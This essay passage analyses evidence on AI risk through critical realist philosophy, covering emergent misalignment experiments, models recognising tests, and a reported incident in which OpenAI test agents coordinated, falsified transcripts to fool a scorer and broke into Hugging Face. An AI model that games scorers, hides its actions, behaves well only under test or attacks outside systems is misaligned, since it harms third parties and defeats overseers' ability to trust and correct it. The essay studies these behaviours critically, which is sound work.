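A test of propensity covers one version of a model, and a small amount of further training can change a model in ways that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the new model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions that they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

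The control experiments are more informative than the main result. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same kind of flawed code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The context in which the assistant supplied the code made the difference. Another variant gave misaligned answers only when the question contained a particular phrase. Someone who tested that model without the phrase would have found almost no misalignment, even though the model had the disposition to give such answers.

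Later researchers produced the effect in other ways. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They obtained rates of up to 40 per cent, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar without training on examples written to be harmful. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, and then misbehaved in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

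These are still regularities between training and behaviour, and Bhaskar would want to know what produces them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the models' internal activity. They found patterns that became stronger in the misaligned models, one of which was also strong when a model processed the speech of morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this pattern in a normal model, it gave misaligned answers, and weakening the pattern in a misaligned model reduced such answers. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

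This partly meets Sayer's demand that anyone who claims an object has a power should explain what about the object gives it that power. Intervening on the pattern is better evidence than observing that it accompanies bad answers, because it shows that the pattern affects the answers. It does not show that the same pattern causes bad answers in every model. The experiments also do not show that the models could carry out what they recommended, because most of the misaligned answers were only statements.

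### What three hundred clean runs show

A company that runs a model 300 times in a simulated office and sees no harmful act cannot conclude that the true rate is zero. If the model acts harmfully with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful act is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0099. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent under those conditions. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* runs without a harmful act is about 3/*n*.

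If customers then use the model a million times under similar conditions, a rate just below the one per cent limit would produce almost 10,000 harmful acts. That figure is an upper limit at this level of confidence, not a forecast. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the company would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing 300 clean runs, and its customers could expect about 100 harmful acts. The company would need about three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

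The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 runs used the same simulated office, the company has learned a good deal about how the model behaves in that office but very little about how it would behave in a hospital or bank, or even in an office where someone threatens to replace it. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, models that had not blackmailed anyone in the control condition did so in most runs once the situation changed, which no number of extra control runs would have revealed.

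### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an interfering cause of the kind Irwin warned about, but it operates inside the closed system. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The tester has then controlled everything except the most important difference between the laboratory and the world, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars presented the same problem. In 2015, regulators found that the company had installed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. Nobody need have planned this in a language model, which may be able to recognise tests simply because it has learned from a great deal of text.

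In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and conversation records collected from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. But the researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the scores do not show how often models make it unprompted or act on it.

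Lynch and colleagues found signs that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In one version of the office scenario, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This comparison is weaker than the others in their study because the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, and something else may have differed between them. Bronson Schoen and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But when they altered how much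 the model's written reasoning dwelt on being tested, they found that the more it did so, the fewer covert actions the model took, so some of the improvement may be specific to tests.

Hiding the signs of a test appears to be difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The exercise tested what an agent can find out, not whether it would then behave differently.

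This can greatly change the earlier calculation. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of the company's 300 clean runs are then evidence of how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Thirty clean runs put the limit at just under 10 per cent, and the company cannot tell which 30 they were. If the model recognises every test, the runs set no limit.

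Capability tests suffer less from this. A model that breaks into a network because it thinks the whole thing is an exercise has still shown that it can break in. But a model might deliberately underperform, which would make a failed test even less informative than it already is, though it would not cast doubt on a success.

The model's propensities are still real. A disposition to behave well only in situations that look like tests is as much a fact about the weights as any other, and researchers discovered it by testing. But it weakens the inference from the laboratory to the world, which Bhaskar's argument from experiments took to be sound in general but could not guarantee in a particular case.

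### Standards that people make

A constructivist can accept all the figures above and still object that people made the tests, the pass marks and the terms. For example, Irregular labels its challenges by difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. This may be due to chance, or what Irregular's staff expected to be hard may differ from what is hard for a model. People also set the threshold for OpenAI's top risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support this rating for both Astra models, but someone had to decide what "novel" and "hardened" mean, and OpenAI could change the definition.

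Researchers' assumptions also affect what they take a result to show. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast two views. "Intelligence realists" hold that intelligence is a single capacity that one can measure in any system, while pluralists hold that there are many capacities, which depend on context and have no common scale. When larger models score better on many tests, the realist sees progress towards general intelligence and the pluralist sees improvement on those tests. The realist is therefore more likely to worry about superintelligence, and the pluralist about separate dangers in separate fields. (Critical realism does not require intelligence realism, since a critical realist can believe in many real capacities as easily as in one.)

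The problem is most acute with words like "deception" and "scheming" because they imply intentions. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The apes did make signs, but the researchers were wrong to call this language.

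Bhaskar would start his reply with an example from the chapter that Ehrbar annotates. People can pick up sticks and stones because they are solid, and it would be absurd to say the reverse. Handling them may be the only way to discover their solidity, but it does not make them solid. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy because of what its weights enable it to do, and it would have had the same weights even if AISI had never built the range. OpenAI can change what "Critical" means, but once the meaning is fixed, it cannot decide whether a given model qualifies.

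This reply works well for capabilities that people can describe in plain terms, such as reading a file that the network was supposed to protect. It works less well for "deception", where the dispute is partly about whether the word applies. It is often best to describe the behavior more plainly. A tester can report in how many runs a model left a relevant fact out of its answer, and whether it did so less often when the fact no longer mattered to its goal. People who disagree about whether machines can have intentions can still agree on those findings and use them to predict what the model will do next.

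The constructivist has a stronger case about which tests exist. AISI designed and built a realistic company network in five months, but nobody can build a realistic parliament or run a society three hundred times to see whether trust in its institutions survives. Laboratory evidence will therefore build up much faster for dangers that can be simulated, such as hacking, than for the slow, accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes, regardless of which is more likely.

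## Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers, which nobody had asked them to do. Like a successful test, an event like this is strong evidence of a causal power, but it is much weaker evidence about why the event happened. Unlike a test, an incident happens once, with many causes acting together, and different combinations of causes could have led to the same result.

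### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to work through a long task by itself. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software using one specified flaw. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without access to the open internet.

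Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the three spent six days at OpenAI examining records. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages on a shared software service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

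Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done, because the specified flaw gave no way into the target. They soon worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues about how it worked. In fact OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code. ("Concluded" and "hope" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and do not imply that they were conscious.)

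A research paper is a transitive object for the people who use it to design better tests. In this case, the paper was also one of the causes of a break-in, even though the agents' conclusion about OpenAI's scorer was false.

### What happened and what anyone recorded

Bhaskar's three domains help to separate what is known about the break-in from what took place. The agents' powers belong to the domain of the real. On 7 July, before these runs began, the weights already enabled the agents to coordinate an attack under the right conditions, although nobody at OpenAI had planned for those conditions. The company had tried to build a closed system, but the shared software service made it open by connecting agents that were supposed to be separate and giving them a route to the internet.

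Everything the agents did belongs to the domain of the actual, whether or not anyone noticed. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to the police, but nobody had yet identified OpenAI's models as the source. OpenAI dates its discovery of suspicious activity to 19 July, and it connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day. For about a week, people knew about the break-in but did not know that OpenAI's AI agents had carried it out.

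Some events never reached the domain of the empirical, so investigators could not study them. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software service that agents had taken control of. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the later board. The agents had also falsified at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, to make it appear that they had run one command when the computer had run another. All the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious trials, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

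The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. These problems matter mainly for claims about motive, which depend on selecting and interpreting what the agents wrote. They cast little doubt on the break-in itself, because both companies have evidence of it from their own systems.

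### Several causes at once

Bhaskar thought that people explain an event in an open system in four steps. They divide the event into parts, redescribe the parts in theoretical terms, reason back to causes that could have produced them, and use other evidence to rule out some of those causes. The break-in divides fairly naturally into parts that may have different explanations. The agents tried to cheat, communicated with one another, got onto the internet and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and nobody stopped them for days.

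Investigators disagree at the second step. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as *reward hacking*, or finding an unintended way to score well, and says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how the scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks had no solution. The difference matters in practice because if OpenAI put every answer out of reach, agents would have less reason to search for answers but as much reason as before to deceive a scorer.

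OpenAI attributes the third step to a combination of the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages from other agents. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them work for longer. The messages evidently had an effect too, because over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack soon joined in, although they had recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

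OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so. When the company reviewed its records, it found that cheating and attempts to enter off-limits parts of the computer system had both become more common over the training runs behind the research model. The models had also learned to cooperate through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks they extended the habit to improvised channels.

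This explanation is plausible, but we would also expect cheating to rise during training if the model was simply becoming more skilful. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a similar model without rewarding the cheating. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations of this question, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a company's remedies would address its causes. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this at OpenAI because the agreed terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

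The fourth step has made some progress. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents explained why they were tampering with transcripts, the reason they gave was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. As far as their written reasoning is a guide, this counts against the theory that they were hiding from human overseers. The finding does not distinguish between the causes OpenAI lists, which are compatible and may all have been necessary.

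The best evidence about a single cause comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. When it gave models the instructions and software its customers use, their propensity to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI cites this as evidence that its products are safer than the agents in the test. But the result also suggests that the company already had measures that would have made the attack much less likely and did not use them.

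California made a similar complaint in November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A company spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

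No court has yet tested these allegations, but OpenAI's own account supports the claim that it missed warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using the software service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed under the load, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack have a reason to switch off filters that would make it refuse, but not to watch it less closely.

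OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This description and Bonta's claim could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. If a house has bad wiring, dry timber and no smoke alarm, a fire on any particular night is unlikely, but an inspector can still foresee one. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because OpenAI runs millions of agents, such events could be very rare per run and still happen every few days. The number of attacks matters more than the rate per run to an outside company that may become the target.

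### Firms, markets and models

Critical realists who write about AI tend to look for causes in companies and markets more than in models. Andrew Dryhurst does so in *Morphogenetic Régulation in action* (2023), a *Journal of Critical Realism* paper written with Sloman and Zahda. Their framework develops Margaret Archer's account of social change, in which existing structures shape what people do, and what people do then reproduces or alters those structures. Dryhurst applies the framework to the internet and asks which economic relations persist as the technology moves from social media platforms to AI.

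Dryhurst criticises *instrumentalism*, the habit of treating AI as a tool and describing it only by what it does. Carrigan (2024) quotes the main passage in *Against an instrumentalist understanding of AI*. Dryhurst accepts that such descriptions are sometimes necessary, but objects that they cover only the present and leave out the people who build AI systems, with their interests and ideals, and the regulations, supply chains and pressures for profit that surround a company. He concludes that AIs are "open complex systems embedded in other open complex systems". Carrigan, a sociologist, considers the point very important but says it can be made without critical realist vocabulary.

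The July incident partly supports Dryhurst, since "tool" poorly describes agents that attacked a company without anyone's instructions. His argument also explains why a list of what the agents did is incomplete without an account of who launched them and why. But it does not show that the surrounding systems alone caused the attack. A model still has its powers even if a firm's history explains how it acquired them, just as wood is still hard even though the tree's history explains how it became so.

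In *Toward AI Realism* (2024), an essay in the journal Spectre, Holly Lewis rejects both the people who expect AI to end life or save the world and the "debunkers" who regard it as pure hype. Lewis's "AI realists" would learn how the technology works, place it in its economic setting and admit their mistakes. Lewis compares this attitude with critical realism because both hold that some processes do not change merely because people perceive them differently. According to Lewis, companies build large models to maximise profit, and stories about celebrity executives obscure both the economic logic and the millions of workers who made the technology possible.

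Lewis would therefore probably find Bonta's emphasis on the culture of one company too narrow. But Lewis also insists that engineers can know how to build a large model without understanding it, and that this makes causes inside the model hard to trace. The dispute about what training did to OpenAI's research model is an example. Carrigan (2024), in *Against Dan McQuillan’s AI realism and for Holly Lewis’s AI realism*, prefers Lewis's use of "AI realism" to McQuillan's, in which the term means an inability to imagine any alternative to the spread of AI. Carrigan doubts that debunkers can keep explaining away what the systems do without giving up on evidence altogether.

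Other critical realists have asked what kind of thing an AI could become. Archer, Douglas Porpora and Jamie Morgan contributed to *Realist Responses to Post-Human Society* (2018), a collection that Morgan edited with Ismael Al-Amoudi. Archer held that what makes someone a person is a first-person perspective, the ability to reflect on their situation and things they care about. She did not require a human body, so she thought an AI might in principle qualify. Porpora used *Star Trek* to consider whether humanism could include persons who are not human, and Morgan returned to Alan Turing's and John Searle's arguments about whether machines can think. Their work is relevant to whether OpenAI's agents could be blamed, since blame usually applies to persons. But an investigator can find out what the agents were able to do, and what made them do it, without deciding whether they were persons.

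Whether the cause of the break-in was in the model or the company depends partly on which difference one wants to explain. Agents with impossible tasks filled the message board, while agents with solvable tasks mostly stayed away. OpenAI's culture cannot explain this difference, because all the agents belonged to the same company in the same week. The explanation must involve the tasks and how the models were disposed to respond to them. OpenAI also resumed testing two days after it discovered that agents had taken over its software. People made that decision, so the model's weights cannot explain it. An explanation would have to include what the staff knew, what their managers rewarded and perhaps what competitors were doing.

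Both explanations concern intransitive objects, since a model's tendencies and a company's incentives exist whether or not an investigator describes them correctly. Whether OpenAI's managers rewarded speed over caution in June 2026, as Bonta's complaint alleges, does not depend on public statements or on how many people believe the complaint. An incentive can also exist without producing its usual result. For example, a manager who stands to gain from an early release may delay it out of conscience or because of a regulator.

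Nobody can rerun OpenAI with a different culture, so the closest available test of claims about its incentives is to compare it with other companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX allege that several of these companies have investigated attacks and similar losses of control. The examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. If the allegations are correct, one company's culture is unlikely to fully explain such incidents.

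The companies use similar training methods and compete in the same market, so the comparison does not show which of these shared causes is responsible. In AISI's exercise of July 2026, agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI does not sell AI models, so such behaviour can occur without the tester having commercial motives. But commercial pressure could still have influenced the model earlier, when a company trained it. To separate the two causes, an investigator would have to compare these models with ones that a public body had trained by the same methods, and with commercial models trained by different methods.

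### Catastrophes that have not happened

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that Christiano fears. That does not prove that none could, although people who doubt the danger sometimes treat it as evidence. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case in which a group of automated agents went on the offensive without authorisation. At the beginning of that month, nobody knew of such a case, but it would have been wrong to infer that agents could not do it, because they had already taken control of OpenAI's software service.

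The absence of an event can be evidence, and its strength depends on how often the event could have happened and how likely people were to notice it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in conditions where, according to some theory, one in 200 will attack an outside system. The theory predicts about five attacks. If the company would notice every attack, the theory gives less than a 1 per cent chance that it will see none, so a clean record is strong evidence against the theory. If the company notices only one attack in ten, the chance of a clean record is about 61 per cent, and the record is only weak evidence. If the agents never face the relevant conditions, a clean record is no evidence about the theory.

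OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so the fact that it detected no other attacks in the same period was weak evidence that there were none. Its monitoring therefore matters to people who want to know what AI systems can do, as well as for legal reasons.

Someone who claims that an unexercised power exists should say what would count as evidence against it. "AI could destroy humanity" is too vague to test because it does not specify which systems, in what circumstances, or by what means. A more useful claim would be that agents with a certain kind of training, when given an impossible task, plenty of time and a way to communicate, will attack outside systems in at least 1 per cent of runs. A tester could build a sealed copy of the network and run such agents thousands of times. If almost none attacked, the claim would be false. Outsiders cannot run this test on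 the most relevant model, a research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not run it even during their investigation.

Defenders of the claim could reply to a clean result that something had masked the tendency. Perhaps the agents recognised the test, or the tester had given them poor tools. Critical realism allows for both explanations, and either may be true. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to *ad hoc* excuses for failed predictions, but an explanation is respectable if people can check it in some other way. For example, a tester could measure how often a model recognises a test, or supply better tools and run the test again. If defenders invent a new mask after every clean result and cannot say how to look for any of them, no observation could count against their claim, and there is no good reason to believe it.

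Another check is to ask, as Sayer does, what in an object gives it a power. If researchers attribute the attacks to a habit that training rewarded, they could train a model without those rewards. If it attacked just as often, they would have to give up that explanation. They might still think the model had the power, since the attacks would be evidence for it, but they would need to find something else in the model that gave it that power.

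The claim that AI systems could take control from people also depends on several claims, each of which could be false on its own. Such systems would have to break into well-defended computers, work together, escape monitoring and resist people who tried to stop them. The July incident is good evidence that AI systems can work together and break in, but much weaker evidence about resistance. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably without warning, so they had no opportunity to resist. When some of the others found that their stolen credentials had stopped working, they wrote that they would wait. But agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so those few responses do not show that agents in general would give up.

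The agents' attempts to rewrite their own past records are a better example of evidence that a power is absent. Many had seen the secret code and wanted to erase the evidence. They had several days, and hundreds of other agents to help them. They became good at faking new entries, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which they had removed old ones by 13 July. The investigators could not rule out a removal that left no trace, or one after that date, when agents had more access to OpenAI's systems. Still, the agents' apparent failure, despite their motive, time and help, is a reason to think that they lacked this power in the conditions of that week.

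## Forecasts and surveys about systems not yet built

Existing models carried out the July attack, but most warnings of catastrophe are about more powerful systems that nobody has built. Such a system has no weights to test and no incidents to investigate. A sceptic could conclude that theories about it have no intransitive object, and that critical realism therefore gives no support to people who warn of an AI takeover. The same reasoning would undercut people who deny the danger, because their claims would have no intransitive object either.

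Critical realists could answer in three ways. They could say that possibilities are real, that existing models already have powers from which people can extrapolate to later models, or that a claim about an unbuilt system is about a type of system, as an engineer's claim about an unbuilt bridge is about a design.

### Possibilities and Rosa's definition of risk

In *A Realist Theory of Science*, Bhaskar included possibilities in his list of intransitive objects, along with things, structures, mechanisms, processes and events. But "possible" has two senses. A detective who says the butler may have done it means only that the evidence so far does not rule it out. A chemist who says a barrel of fuel may explode means that the fuel has the power to explode. Only the chemist's kind of possibility is independent of what people know. The detective's disappears when the butler produces an alibi,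 although nothing about the crime has changed.

An AI takeover is possible in the chemist's sense only if something that exists now has the power to bring it about, perhaps through several steps. The obvious candidates are today's chips, training methods, companies and engineers. But the more steps are needed, the less we can infer about present dangers from that power. The metal ores and oil deposits of 1800 had, in a very weak sense, the power to become a jet aircraft, but we can learn almost nothing about the dangers of 1800 from that.

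Bhaskar later argued that absences are real too. Irwin explains that this does not mean Santa Claus, unicorns or caloric exist. The lack of a reliable way to control very powerful AI may be an important fact about the present. It is also a fact that no superintelligence exists, but that does not give researchers a machine whose properties they can study.

The sociologist Eugene Rosa defined a risk as a situation or event in which something people value, including people themselves, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition places the possibility of harm in the present. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (1998), Rosa combined realism about risks with what he called epistemological hierarchicalism, roughly the view that some claims to know about risks are better founded than others. This is close to critical realism's combination of ontological realism and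 judgemental rationality. An unstable hillside above a village is a risk in Rosa's sense even if no villager has noticed it. Similarly, AI risk could exist before anyone builds a dangerous machine, because AI companies and the people they might harm are already in a situation with an uncertain outcome.

In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) objected that if a risk is a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low or use it to compare options. They proposed defining risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity and the severity of those consequences for something people value. Rosa (2010) replied in *The logical status of risk* that such definitions contradict themselves by mixing what exists with what people know about it.

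Aven and Renn's objection matters for AI because few people dispute that something is at stake or that the outcome is uncertain, but many disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. Rosa's definition counts both as risks. Rosa's defenders could add that the world contains real chances, as a loaded die has a real tendency to land on six. But people measure that tendency by throwing the die many times, which they can't do with the future of AI. The definition gives talk of AI risk a real object, but people need other evidence to judge how large the risk is.

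### Extrapolating from existing models

The models that companies have already built are a firmer starting point. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that forecast, in April and May 2026, the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year at 80 per cent success. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was nearly the level the panel had expected by the end of the year.

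A trend like this is a regular pattern of events, and Bhaskar would ask what produces it. Plausible causes include more computing power, better training methods and investors willing to pay for both, any of which could fail. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) pointed out that exponential growth cannot go on forever in a finite system, but that does not establish when the growth will end. The article also found no sign that models were still improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, but the METR result shows that this observation revealed little about the following year.

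It is also unclear how far a longer time horizon bears on takeover. The measure covers software tasks, whereas a takeover would require overcoming people trying to stop it. A model's tendencies are harder to extrapolate than its capabilities, because a little further training can change them, as Betley and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Extrapolation is therefore most reliable for the capabilities of the next few models, if companies train them by similar methods, and least reliable for the tendencies of much later systems.

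### Claims about a type of system

An engineer can know that a bridge of a certain design would collapse in a strong wind, even if nobody ever builds it. The claim is about how a certain shape and certain materials would behave in that wind. Many arguments about AI have the same form. For example, some people argue from decision theory that a machine with a fixed goal will tend to avoid being switched off. They may be right even if no company ever makes such a machine.

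Engineers know the properties of steel well enough to calculate from a drawing how a bridge will behave. An AI company's plans specify the size of the model, the training text and the training method, but nobody can calculate from them what the finished model will be disposed to do. Theorists therefore tend to define a type of machine by its behaviour, as with the machine that has a fixed goal. They can then reason precisely about the type, but they still have to show that a real training method would produce a machine of that type.

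A type defined by its training method is easier to investigate because researchers can build small examples. Bridge engineers also test scale models in wind tunnels, but they have well-tested rules for converting the results to full size, and AI researchers have few such rules for dispositions. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion weights, which gave them good reason to look for it in large models but no formula for predicting how strong it would be.

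*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more ambitious claim about a type of system. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to remain free of errors for a century or more, while the system kept modifying itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere. The argument gives a reason to doubt any guarantee of safety. But physical laws rule out perpetual motion, whereas the evidence against error-free software is mainly that nobody has produced and maintained any on this scale. A system might also have errors without any of them leading to disaster.

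Optimists also rely on systems not yet built. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in another of the interviews that future AI systems trying to manipulate people will have to get past their targets' own AI assistants, which will block them as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This claim concerns how two types of system would interact, and researchers could begin to test it by setting existing models against each other.

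Forecasts and survey answers about systems not yet built are best understood as claims about types of system, because people can state the conditions and look for evidence now. This interpretation does not establish whether or when anyone will build a system of the relevant type.

### Bhaskar on prediction

Nobody can deduce a society's future from a theory, partly because social systems are open. In the chapter that Ehrbar annotates, Bhaskar adds that societies change in kind, so nobody should expect social theories to anticipate genuinely new developments. Popper had made a related point about knowledge: if people could predict exactly what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. The accuracy of AI forecasts depends heavily on future discoveries, as well as on what governments and investors do.

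In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he saw a high risk of takeover within three years. No theory of AI systems could imply that date, because it also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. But Christiano was judging a probability rather than making a deduction, and Bhaskar's argument does not rule that out. Weather forecasters judge probabilities in an open system every day, and they can check thousands of past forecasts to see whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI takeovers.

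Waiting until the deadline would settle little. Suppose "high risk" means 30 per cent and a sceptic puts the chance at 1 per cent. The sceptic then gives a 99 per cent chance of no takeover by November 2029, and Christiano gives 70 per cent. If no takeover happens, the evidence will favour the sceptic by 99 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1, which should change few minds. A takeover would favour Christiano by 30 to 1, but that information would come too late to be of much use.

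Confident denials have the same problem. In July 2025, Brookings concluded that the prospect of general intelligence "seems remote" and that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem of control. These are also forecasts about an open system, and the second implies at least a rough date. Brookings argued that there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. By December 2026, the Astra models had done original security research in AISI's tests, which is not AI research but is evidence of some of the skills involved. The claim that a takeover will never happen is stronger still, since it covers every system that anyone will ever build.

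Bhaskar thought people should instead judge a social theory by its power to explain. A good theory can account for a new development without ad hoc changes, at least after it has happened and perhaps even before. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to other misbehaviour. This theory fits the July attack fairly well, though nobody has established that it is the right explanation. The Brookings article described AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. Its account can also accommodate the attack, because it allowed that a badly specified task may lead to unwanted subgoals. But it predicted that the consequences would stay within particular domains, and the attack spread from a test to an unrelated company.

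Bhaskar also conjectured that hidden structures become easier to see in periods of crisis, which partly makes up for the lack of experiments. If so, incidents may improve theories of AI risk more than they improve forecasts of its timing.

### Surveys of what people expect

Surveys of experts are evidence of what experts believe, and those beliefs can quickly go out of date. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. According to Brookings, the report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, reasoning, memory and other abilities.

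Models have since done things that are hard to reconcile with the worst of those weaknesses, including breaking into AISI's hardened network without human help. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. These results do not show that the 76 per cent were wrong, because they were asked about scaling up existing approaches, and companies have changed their methods as well as their scale. But the survey records opinion in early 2025, and people should not cite it as a description of what current models cannot do.

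The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. A solution by then favours the higher forecast over the lower by 2.7 to 1. It does not refute the lower forecast, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen often.

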